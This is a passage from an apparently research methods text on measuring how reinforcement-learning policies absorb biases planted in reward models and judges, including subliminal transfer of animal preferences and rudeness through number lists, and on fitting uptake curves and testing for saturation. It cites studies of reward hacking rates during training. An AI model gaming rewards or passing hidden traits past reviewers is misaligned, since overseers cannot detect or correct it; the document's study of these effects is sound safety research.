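### From a reward gap to a shift in the policy

Chen and colleagues measured reward gaps of 0.48 and 0.53 on two datasets, but these shifted the policy by only about 0.08 and 0.12 nats. Dividing each shift by its gap gives an estimate of the pressure λ that training reached, about 0.17 on the first dataset and 0.23 on the second. With further training, λ could have passed 1, making the shift larger than the gap. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of updates, so these ratios can't be converted into a rate of uptake per step.

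Uptake varied between types of planted sequence, even though each received the same bonus in the labels. Random strings of capital letters gained the most log-probability, followed by emoji and then punctuation. Neither the training algorithm (PPO or GRPO) nor the policy model (a 2-billion-parameter Gemma or a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen) made a significant difference. Scores for overlap with the reference answers were almost the same with and without the planted sequences, as expected from such a small shift.

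The four reward models that Hahm and colleagues trained on biased data allow a rougher comparison at much higher uptake. The table shows each reward gap divided by the standard deviation of that reward model's scores.

| Reward model | Gap in matched pairs | Gap among the starting policy's responses | Highest keyword rate under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.36 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| InfoRM | 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.59 |
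| WARM | 0.66 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| RRM | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.67 |

The bonus for the word itself varied more than fourfold, but the keyword rate did not rise with it. RRM had the weakest bonus and still produced more uptake than InfoRM. The gap among the starting policy's own responses was nearly the same for all four reward models, which explains why their best-of-N curves were almost identical. The word was so closely tied to quality in this policy that its own bonus made little difference.

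### A bias with no visible trace

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied a much fainter bias. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through data that shows no sign of it, such as a preference for owls transferred through lists of numbers. Earlier experiments trained one model on text or labels from another. Kim and Choi asked whether a judge's scores alone could transfer a trait.

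Their policies were a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each policy wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, and its judge was a copy of the policy's starting model with a planted preference for one animal. The preference came either from a prompt ("You love elephants") or from fine-tuning. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list. Lists that broke the rules, for example by naming the animal, received the lowest reward in their group.

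Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal, such as a tiger rather than an elephant. For that pair, they tracked the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" on 40 test items. Transfer is half the difference between the two runs' changes in this margin, so effects common to both judges cancel. Training lasted 80 GRPO steps of 256 responses each, with λ_max = 25.

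The two policies, two ways of planting the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave 48 combinations, or cells. Kim and Choi excluded two cells because the starting policy wrote too few valid lists, and ran 8 to 28 pairs of runs in each of the other 46. In 17 cells they established transfer toward the judge's animal at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about 5% of such findings should be false. An eighteenth cell narrowly missed that level but met their own limit of 10%. They established no transfer in the opposite direction. Six of the eighteen cells used lists of numbers.

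The effects were small. Transfer averaged 0.035 in these cells, meaning the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed by about 7% between partner runs. Individual pairs of runs varied much more than the cells did, so a single pair would have been almost useless.

The judges' scores contained a faint pattern that the policy could learn from. In the word lists, judges gave higher scores to words that shared letters with their animal's name. In the number lists, each animal's prompt shifted the judge toward larger or smaller numbers. These shifts largely remained when the prompt told the judge that it hated the animal, so they came mostly from the animal's name being in the prompt. Planting a bias by prompting a judge may therefore also introduce preferences unrelated to what the instruction means.

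Reinforcing one list changes the policy's weights, which can also make the word "elephant" slightly more or less likely. The elephant judge's preference spreads to the policy if, by chance, the lists it favours tend to be the ones that make the word more likely. Kim and Choi measured this match between the judge's preferences and the lists' effects before training. For each pair of animals, they used eight judges that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning. Across 48 combinations of judge and pair, the match had a correlation of 0.65 with later transfer. For elephants and tigers, transfer was −0.093 with one seed and +0.092 with another. Varying a property of a reward model with only one seed per setting could therefore give a misleading curve.

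### Doubling the planted difference

The closest this study comes to a sweep over b is a test in which both judges scored every list. Kim and Choi split the reward into the average of the two scores and half their difference, then multiplied the half-difference by a weight. A weight of 1 reproduces the ordinary reward, while a weight of 0 gives partner runs identical rewards, so any transfer is due to chance. The table shows results for two Llama cells, both with sloths and lemurs and eight pairs of runs per weight.

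| Weight | Transfer, fine-tuned judge and word lists | KL | Transfer, prompted judge and number lists | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.034 | 1.04 | 0.004 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 1.13 | 0.089 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 1.06 | 0.045 | – |

Removing the difference between the judges removed the transfer of the planted preference, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.031. The policies' KL divergence stayed about the same, so the planted preference had accounted for almost none of it.

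The effect of doubling the difference is unclear, because transfer rose in one cell and fell in the other, and neither change was significant. The fall may well be noise, because eight further pairs of runs in that cell with the ordinary reward gave a transfer of only 0.031. GRPO's division by the spread of scores shouldn't have hidden a stronger effect, because the difference between the judges made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, and doubling it would barely have changed the spread. The experiment establishes the cause of the transfer, but its three points can't show whether uptake grows in proportion to the bias or levels off.

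Another test replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values in the same order. Transfer was 0.060 in the first cell and 0.095 in the second, not detectably different from before, so the order of the responses was enough to transfer the bias. This suggests one way uptake could level off as b grows. Once every response with the trait ranks above every response without it, a larger bonus can't change the order.

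### A third of the transfer at a sixth of the KL

In the cell with number lists, the ordinary reward sums log-probabilities over the whole list, which strongly favours short lists. When Kim and Choi averaged over tokens instead, the policy's KL divergence fell by 85%, from 0.91 to 0.14, but transfer fell by only 63%, from 0.089 to 0.033. Subtracting the starting policy's log-probability from the reward gave a similar result, with a KL divergence of 0.16 and a transfer of 0.043.

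If transfer were proportional to KL, only about 15% of it would have remained with the averaged reward. If it were proportional to the distance d, 39% would have remained, which is very close to the measured figure. The logistic model predicts proportionality to d for small effects, because both the log-odds and d grow in proportion to λ. The agreement is only suggestive, because the original 0.089 was probably somewhat high, as the extra runs showed, and the three rewards differ in more than how far they move the policy. Kim and Choi also measured KL on the test items about animals, not on the lists that the policy learned to write.

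### Rude and harsh judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. The partner judges' prompts named the opposite quality (polite, gentle or neutral). The policy still wrote only word or number lists, and it was tested with questions about its own manner. The next table covers rudeness and harshness. Effects are average transfer divided by its standard deviation across 40 pairs of runs, and a negative value means the policy moved away from the judge's trait.

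| Policy and lists | Rude judge, established effects | Rude judge, step 80 | Harsh judge, established effects | Harsh judge, step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, words | 0.33 to 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.75 to 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57 to −0.49 | −0.57 | 0.36 to 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Llama, words | none | −0.06 | none | 0.07 |
| Llama, numbers | none | −0.01 | none | 0.10 |

The result often depended on the training step. With word lists, the rude judge had a clear effect on Qwen during training, but the effect was no longer significant by step 80. With number lists, Qwen first moved toward rudeness, then reversed, and from step 48 it was measurably more polite than its partner. Qwen also reversed under the persuasive judge, moving toward that judge's trait at steps 8 and 16 and away from it by step 64. The harsh judge's effect through number lists did not appear until step 48.

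Kim and Choi attribute the reversals to changes in the accidental match as the policy trains. A list that makes "rude" more likely in the starting policy may make it less likely 50 steps later. The logistic model doesn't include this effect because it ties the bonus directly to the trait.

Longer training can also undo most of the transfer. In a 160-step run of one of the animal cells at a constant learning rate, transfer peaked at about 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end. In the main experiment, the learning rate shrank to zero by step 80, so a curve that flattened there might only show that the policy had almost stopped changing.

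The effects on answers were tiny. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve of the animal cells, and the choice of animal moved toward the judge's in two of them, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift was significant after correction for twelve tests. For rudeness and harshness, they inferred choices from the probabilities of the possible answers, and these moved by at most one percentage point. In the runs where Qwen became more polite on the main test, it shifted toward rudeness on forced-choice and open questions.

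They call this a safety risk because no one could find the trait by reading the training data. The results are evidence that the channel exists, but not yet that users would notice a change in what they read. Both policies were small and training was short, so the effect in a large production run is unknown.

### Larger judges and the missing experiment

Kim and Choi also used judges with 8 billion parameters, the closest any of these experiments comes to testing size with a planted bias. They chose eight cells with established transfer and trained each policy with an 8B judge from its own model family and with one from the other family. None of the 16 combinations met their criterion. Average transfer fell from 0.041 with the original judges to −0.007 with the same-family judges and 0.012 with the other-family judges. Some of this drop is expected, because choosing cells with established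 transfer tends to favor those where chance had inflated it.

Size is probably not the main reason. When the Llama and Qwen policies swapped judges of roughly their own size, no cell met the criterion either, and average transfer fell from 0.016 to 0.002. All these judges' scores had traces of the planted preference about as strong as those in the original judges' scores. But they favoured different lists, and their preferences correlated at no more than 0.12 with those of the policy's own judge. None of these judges was a copy of the policy's starting model.

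This limitation applies to biases that spread through an accidental match between judge and policy. If a reward model gives a bonus to responses containing "overall", the policy can get the bonus by writing the word, whichever model the reward model came from. The failure of the 8B judges is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger reward model would pass on a visible bias.

A proper test would use reward models of perhaps four sizes from one model family, trained on the same prompts and responses. Each size needs three versions:

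- a control with ordinary labels
- the same control with an exact bonus added to its score
- a reward model that learns the bias from altered labels

The version with the added bonus keeps b fixed, so it shows how the other errors of small and large reward models affect uptake. The version with altered labels also lets b vary with reward-model size. Before training any policy, the experimenter would measure b in matched pairs, along with the spread of the other scores. With three random seeds per size, the design needs 24 reward models and at least 36 policy runs. Every run starts from the same policy, in which the trait is unrelated to quality.

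Each biased policy should be compared with the control of the same size, both at equal λ and at equal KL. If uptake with the added bonus is the same for all sizes at equal λ but rises with size at equal KL, the rise comes from the larger models' smaller errors, as in the calculated example. If the gap in matched pairs grows with size when the bias comes from labels, larger models are learning the bias more fully. Another set of reward models, trained on labels in which the word is only correlated with better answers, would show whether larger models are better at separating the word from answer quality.

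## Plotting against KL, fitting the curve and judging its shape

An uptake experiment measures the trait rate at every checkpoint. Whether growth in that rate seems to speed up or level off depends heavily on the axes, so it helps to know what curve a constant bonus produces on each axis before interpreting a bend.

### One run on four axes

The table below uses the example from the logistic prediction, with σ = b = 1 and a starting rate of 5%, and assumes training without a penalty in which λ rises by 1 every 100 steps. It shows how fast the trait grows early, midway and late in a 500-step run, in percentage points per unit of each horizontal axis.

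| Growth per | Rate, steps 0–100 | Rate, 200–300 | Rate, 400–500 | Log-odds, 0–100 | Log-odds, 200–300 | Log-odds, 400–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 7.5 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| nat of KL | 13.8 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 1.84 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| unit of d | 10.2 | 29.0 | 19.6 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| unit of proxy reward | 7.0 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The rate is S-shaped on every axis except KL, where it flattens from the start. The log-odds are nearly straight on those other axes, but their slope against KL falls almost tenfold, even though the bonus stays constant.

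Plotting log-odds against d is therefore a good default for runs of one reinforcement learning algorithm. But the curve stays straight only while quality accounts for most of the KL. If the bonus is the only useful signal and the run starts at 5%, d can't exceed 1.73 while the log-odds can rise without limit, so the curve bends sharply upward near the end.

Plotting against proxy reward brings the best-of-N and reinforcement learning curves closer together, but proxy reward already contains the bonus. In the bonus-only run, the gain in proxy reward is exactly b times the uptake, so the plot is a straight line whatever the policy does. Subtracting the bonus before plotting avoids this.

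Logarithmic axes change the shape again. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rates of models trained on mathematics problems with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is compute in GPU-hours, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. On a logarithmic compute axis, this curve is steepest at C_mid. On an ordinary axis it is steepest earlier, at C_mid · ((B − 1)/(B + 1))^(1/B), and if B is 1 or less it never accelerates at all. The main recipe had C_mid = 2,542 and B = 1.92, which puts the steepest point on an ordinary axis at about 1,400 GPU-hours. Between 1,400 and 2,542 hours, the same fitted curve speeds up on one axis and slows down on the other.

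### A best-of-N table, worked through

Hahm and colleagues ran a version of their keyword experiment without the trigger phrase "can you". They trained the starting policy only on good responses that contained "AI" and poor responses that didn't, so it used the word in about half of its responses to any prompt. They then trained a reward model as before and applied best-of-N. The table shows their measured rates and adds the log-odds, the KL from the usual formula and a ceiling.

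| N | Rate of "AI" | Ceiling | Log-odds | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% | −0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% | 1.49 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 2.68 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 97.2% | 99.99% | 3.55 | 1.84 | 1.35 |

Each doubling of N multiplies the odds by about 2.5 on average. Successive doublings add 0.80, 0.87, 1.19 and 0.86 in log-odds, with a mean of 0.93. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the 1.19 is about 0.2, so it is consistent with the other three. The same doublings add 19.6, 16.6, 12.0 and 3.6 percentage points, which looks like saturation even though the log-odds gains show no steady decline.

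The same numbers look different on other axes, even though the reward model did not change. The log-odds grow by 1.8, 2.4, 4.0 and 3.4 per unit of d, which looks like acceleration, but by 4.2, 2.0, 2.1 and 1.4 per nat of KL, which looks like a slowdown.

A constant gap in scores between responses with and without "AI" can explain the whole table. If every prompt has the same starting rate, both responses in a best-of-2 pair have "AI" 20.6% of the time, and only one does 49.6% of the time. To reach the 65.0% rate for best-of-2, responses with "AI" must win about 90% of these mixed pairs. If scores are normal with equal spread in both groups, that corresponds to a gap of 1.8 standard deviations. Fitted to only the first two rows, the model predicts 81.7%, 91.8% and 96.4% for the other three. The measured rates were 81.6%, 93.6% and 97.2%.

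The table shows a rise in the trait, not uptake, because this version of the experiment had no control reward model. Much of the gap probably comes from better content, as in the main experiment.

The ceiling is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the starting rate. This is the chance that at least one of the N responses contains the word. No reward model, however biased, can raise the rate above it, because best-of-N can only select from the responses the policy generated. The measured rise was 79% of the largest possible rise at N = 2 and 95% at N = 16.

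When prompts have different starting rates, the right ceiling is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over prompts, which is always lower than the pooled figure. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same average for Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If 2% of prompts never produced "AI", the ceiling could not exceed 98%, however large N became. The last 2.8% of responses without the word might therefore come from a few such prompts. Counting the responses with and without "AI" for each prompt would show whether they do.

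### KL values that don't belong on one axis

Different optimizers can produce different uptake at the same KL. In the constant-gap model, best-of-16 reaches 96.4% uptake at a KL of 1.84 nats. The ideal exponentially tilted policy with the same scores and the same KL reaches only 93.5%, so it leaves out the word nearly twice as often. Actual reinforcement learning usually ends at a much higher KL than either, which would widen the gap.

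The direction of the divergence also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives both directions for best-of-N. At N = 16, the usual direction, KL(best-of-N ‖ reference), is 1.84 nats, while the reverse, KL(reference ‖ best-of-N) = N − 1 − log N, is 12.2 nats.

Prompts need separate curves when the bias affects them differently. In the main experiment of Hahm and colleagues, the keyword rate pooled across prompts with and without the trigger rose by only 1.8 in log-odds by N = 16, about half the 3.7 gained in the version without a trigger (table above). If both groups had gained 3.7, the pooled rate would have reached about 88% instead of 60%. At least one group must have gained much less, but the pooled curve can't show which.

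Total KL also grows with response length, so doubling the length at the same KL per token multiplies d by 1.41. If a planted word becomes more common at the same rate in two runs, the slope against d will be 29% lower in the run with responses twice as long. A second plot of uptake against KL per token shows whether length explains the difference.

### Fitting the curve

The raw data at each checkpoint are a count of k responses with the trait out of n. A binomial likelihood measures how probable a proposed curve makes those counts, so more precise points get more weight. Ordinary least squares on the log-odds fails when a count is zero, and it treats all points as equally precise. In the best-of-N table, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.09 at N = 1 but 0.27 at N = 16, where only 14 responses lacked the word.

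Three kinds of curve cover most of what an experimenter wants to distinguish. Let L be the rise in log-odds since the start and p the trait rate:

- *Constant slope*: L = s·d, as for a constant bonus.
- *Bending*: L = d(α − βd) or L = d(α − β log d), borrowed from the overoptimization laws. A positive β means that uptake slows, and a negative one that it speeds up.
- *Free ceiling*: p = A / (1 + exp(−(a + s·d))), where A can be below 100%.

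Adding more parameters to the curve may not improve the fit. Gao and colleagues also tried the power law d(α − βd^γ) for gold reward, but the best fits had a small γ, which makes the curve almost the same as the logarithmic form.

For a trait that varies by degree, such as flattery, the average score replaces the log-odds, and the baseline is a straight line in d. The argument Aouad and colleagues used to limit the gain in quality to σ√(2K) applies to any normally distributed score, so no policy can move the average of such a score by more than 1.41 starting standard deviations per unit of d. A measured shift above that limit points to an error in the KL or to a score that isn't close to normal.

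The compute formula of Khatri and colleagues can be a poor choice for a rare planted trait, because its slope on a log-log plot of gain against compute can only fall. In the 500-step example, the log-log slope of uptake against steps rises from 1.6 between steps 100 and 200 to 1.7 between steps 200 and 300. No choice of ceiling, midpoint and steepness can reproduce that rise.

#### Seeds as a random effect

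Treating every response as independent makes the fit far too confident, because all responses from one run share the same training history. A mixed model gives each seed its own starting level and slope and estimates how much these vary:

log-odds(p) = a + u_seed + (s + v_seed) · d.

The terms u and v are random effects, assumed to come from normal distributions centred on zero. Prompts can have random effects too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) uses a random effect for each participant's skill to account for repeated results from the same person.

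When uptake is plotted against training steps, seeds may differ mainly in when uptake starts, so the fit should allow a separate horizontal shift for each seed's curve. *SimHack* (2026) predicts a distribution of onset times for reward hacking instead of a single time, because repeated runs of the same recipe can follow different paths.

Three seeds are too few to measure the spread of u and v well, so it is better to show each seed's curve than to rely on one narrow band. Standard tools may not solve this yet. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics toolkit for AI evaluations, lists validation of its intervals for multiple runs as still missing. Simulating runs with a known curve and refitting them is a simple way to check whether the intervals are wide enough.

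#### Predicting later checkpoints

A close fit to the fitted data is weak evidence of the curve's shape. Cheng and colleagues fitted the saturating formula above and a straight line in log compute to data from two runs up to step 200. Both curves explained over 99% of the variation on average and were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to step 350, one run followed the line more closely and the other saturated.

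The best-of-N table shows the same problem on a small scale. Up to N = 4, the keyword rate is almost exactly linear in d, rising by 45 and then 46 points per unit. Extending the line through the N = 1 and N = 4 points gives 95% at N = 8, close to the measured 93.6%, but an impossible 107% at N = 16. Fitting a line in log-odds against log N through the same two points gives 91.1% at N = 8, which is slightly worse, and 95.9% at N = 16, which is much better.

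The experimenter should therefore choose a cut-off before looking at the later data, fit each candidate curve to the checkpoints before it, and compare the candidates by their likelihood on the checkpoints after it. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) holds out about the last 29% of each run on average. Leaving out random checkpoints is too easy a test, because each one can be predicted closely from its neighbours. Leaving out a whole seed also tests whether the curve fits a new run.

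Ceilings are especially easy to get wrong. Khatri and colleagues tested this on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours that levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, but starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered it to 0.74. Their saturating formula gave 0.645 both times. Three repeated runs of their recipe had ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and the researchers suggest a margin of error of 0.02.

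Even with a suitable formula, a ceiling can't be estimated from data that never approach it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits ceilings only for its 20-million-parameter models, the only ones whose runs began to saturate. It estimates that larger models would need about ten times as much compute per run. If the interval for the ceiling A includes 100%, the experiment has not shown that a planted bias levels off below full expression.

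### Testing for saturation

The simplest test is to train longer. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained on easier coding problems hacked the reward less often by step 400. Slower learning could have explained this, so the researchers extended every run to 800 steps. Hacking rates and performance hardly changed, which is good evidence that the runs had levelled off under those settings. But a KL penalty can also stop the hacking rate from rising, so the rate might go higher under other settings. Raising λ tests that possibility.

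A rate near 100% has to flatten, whether or not the bias is still growing. A rise from 97.2% to 98.6% is only 1.4 points, but it doubles the odds. At that level, counting the few responses without the trait is more informative than plotting the rate.

Uptake can stall at a much lower level if responses lose diversity. Suppose it stalls at 70%. If every prompt produces the trait in 70% of its responses, about 94% of GRPO groups of eight contain responses both with and without the trait, so training can still compare the two. If 70% of prompts always produce the trait and the rest never do, no group contains both, and a larger bonus can't help. Logging the share of mixed groups distinguishes the two cases.

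Average entropy, which measures how varied the outputs are overall, is a weaker check. Khatri and colleagues compared two runs with different batch sizes. Entropy fell along nearly the same path in both, but the run with larger batches performed much better. Cheng and colleagues measured variety more directly by having a language model identify the strategy behind each solution. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the 16 responses the original model wrote to the same question. Training can therefore narrow the policy overall while making some rare behaviour common enough to reinforce.

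The training recipe can also set the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised the pass rate's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. A similar change might move the plateau of a planted trait, so a plateau under one recipe may not be a property of the reward model.

The measurement can also create a plateau. If a detector finds 90% of true cases, the measured rate levels off at 90% even when every response has the trait. The measured rate also depends on the conditions of measurement. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the hacking rate of two Qwen models peaked between 80% and 90% during training but was over 96% in the final evaluation.

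### Testing for acceleration

Growth that accelerates only in percentage terms may be the ordinary spread of a rare trait, so acceleration should also appear in log-odds. But the log-odds scale suits a trait that is either present or absent, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a cut-off can turn smooth progress into an apparent jump. Suppose a detector counts a response as flattering when its score is at least three standard deviations above the starting average, and training raises the average by half a standard deviation per checkpoint. If scores are normally distributed, the counted rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2%, 7%, 16%, 31% and 50%, while the gain in log-odds per checkpoint shrinks from 1.5 to 0.8. The trait seems to accelerate when plotted as a rate and to slow down when plotted in log-odds. A plot of the average score would show that it grows steadily.

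Varying the starting rate helps to identify the cause of a real bend. If the bonus is constant, runs that start at 1%, 5% and 20% should give parallel lines when log-odds are plotted against λ. Ordinary policy gradients cause a bend in the plot against training steps, at about the same trait rate in every run. A varying bonus causes a bend at the same λ whatever the starting rate.

An experimenter can raise the starting rate by fine-tuning the policy on a few examples with the trait before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* does this with examples of hacking. The share of these examples in the fine-tuning data affected both when hacking began to rise quickly and how common it became, although one Llama model's hacking rate stayed near zero even after this fine-tuning. The test works only if the policies are otherwise alike. In *SimHack*, one policy hacked more often than another before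 training but took much longer to reach a hacking rate above half.

Combining results across prompts or seeds can also change the curve's apparent shape, so a sudden rise should be visible in individual runs and on similar prompts. If it also appears in a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the planted word, it is probably not an artefact of counting. Such jumps occur elsewhere in deep learning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sudden changes in how well models learn facts as model size or the mix of training data varies, and these changes remain visible in validation loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

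The time of onset should be reported as a range because it depends on the thresholds that define it. Wang, Hao and colleagues required both the reward gap and the frequency of the trait to pass a threshold, and repeated the calculation for 12 pairs of thresholds fixed in advance. They used the most common result as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as an interval. A wide interval is a sign that the trait spread gradually.

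### Testing for competition

The comparison of gold reward at equal KL should cover only the KL range that both the biased run and its control reached, because extrapolating either curve would make the result depend on the formula fitted to it.

Pairing runs by seed removes some of the noise, but a small number of pairs may still not be enough to detect a loss. Suppose the average loss is 0.28, as in the earlier worked comparison, and the loss varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. With five pairs, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53. With three, it runs from −0.22 to 0.78, so the data are consistent with no loss.

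The gold standard must also be neutral toward the trait, unless the experimenter considers the trait itself a harm. In the experiments of Hahm and colleagues, GPT-4.1 judged quality and usually preferred the version without "AI" when the content was similar. Such a judge would lower the biased policy's score for using the word, even if its answers were otherwise as good as the control's. The experimenter can estimate this effect by scoring matched pairs with the gold judge, and report it separately from the loss in content.

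### Errors that can produce any of these shapes

Researchers who train with only one seed can mistake the timing of that run for an effect of the bias, and without a control they can also mistake the effects of ordinary training for uptake.

Choosing the best checkpoint is a subtler error. If the true rate stays at 10% and is measured with 500 responses at each of 20 checkpoints, the highest measurement will be about 12.5% on average, so reporting the peak overstates uptake by about 2.5 points through noise alone. Choosing the checkpoint by quality can also distort measured uptake. For the models without a built-in link between "AI" and quality, Hahm and colleagues reported the keyword rate at the checkpoint with the highest win rate. Keyword rate and win rate rose together during training, with rank correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama, so this choice favoured checkpoints where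 the keyword was common. If the bias had conflicted with quality, the same rule would have favoured checkpoints where the keyword was rare. Comparing all runs at a step or KL fixed in advance avoids both problems.

A detector's error rates can also change as the policy's style changes. The imperfect detector in the earlier sample-size example measures a true rate of 5% as 6.4%. If responses become longer and warmer, and the detector then wrongly flags 6% of those without the trait instead of 2%, the measured rate rises to 10.2% even though the true rate has not changed. The control run removes this error only if its style changes in the same way, which is unlikely when the planted trait affects style. Hand-labelling a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses from early, middle and late checkpoints of both runs gives separate error rates for correcting each part of the curve.
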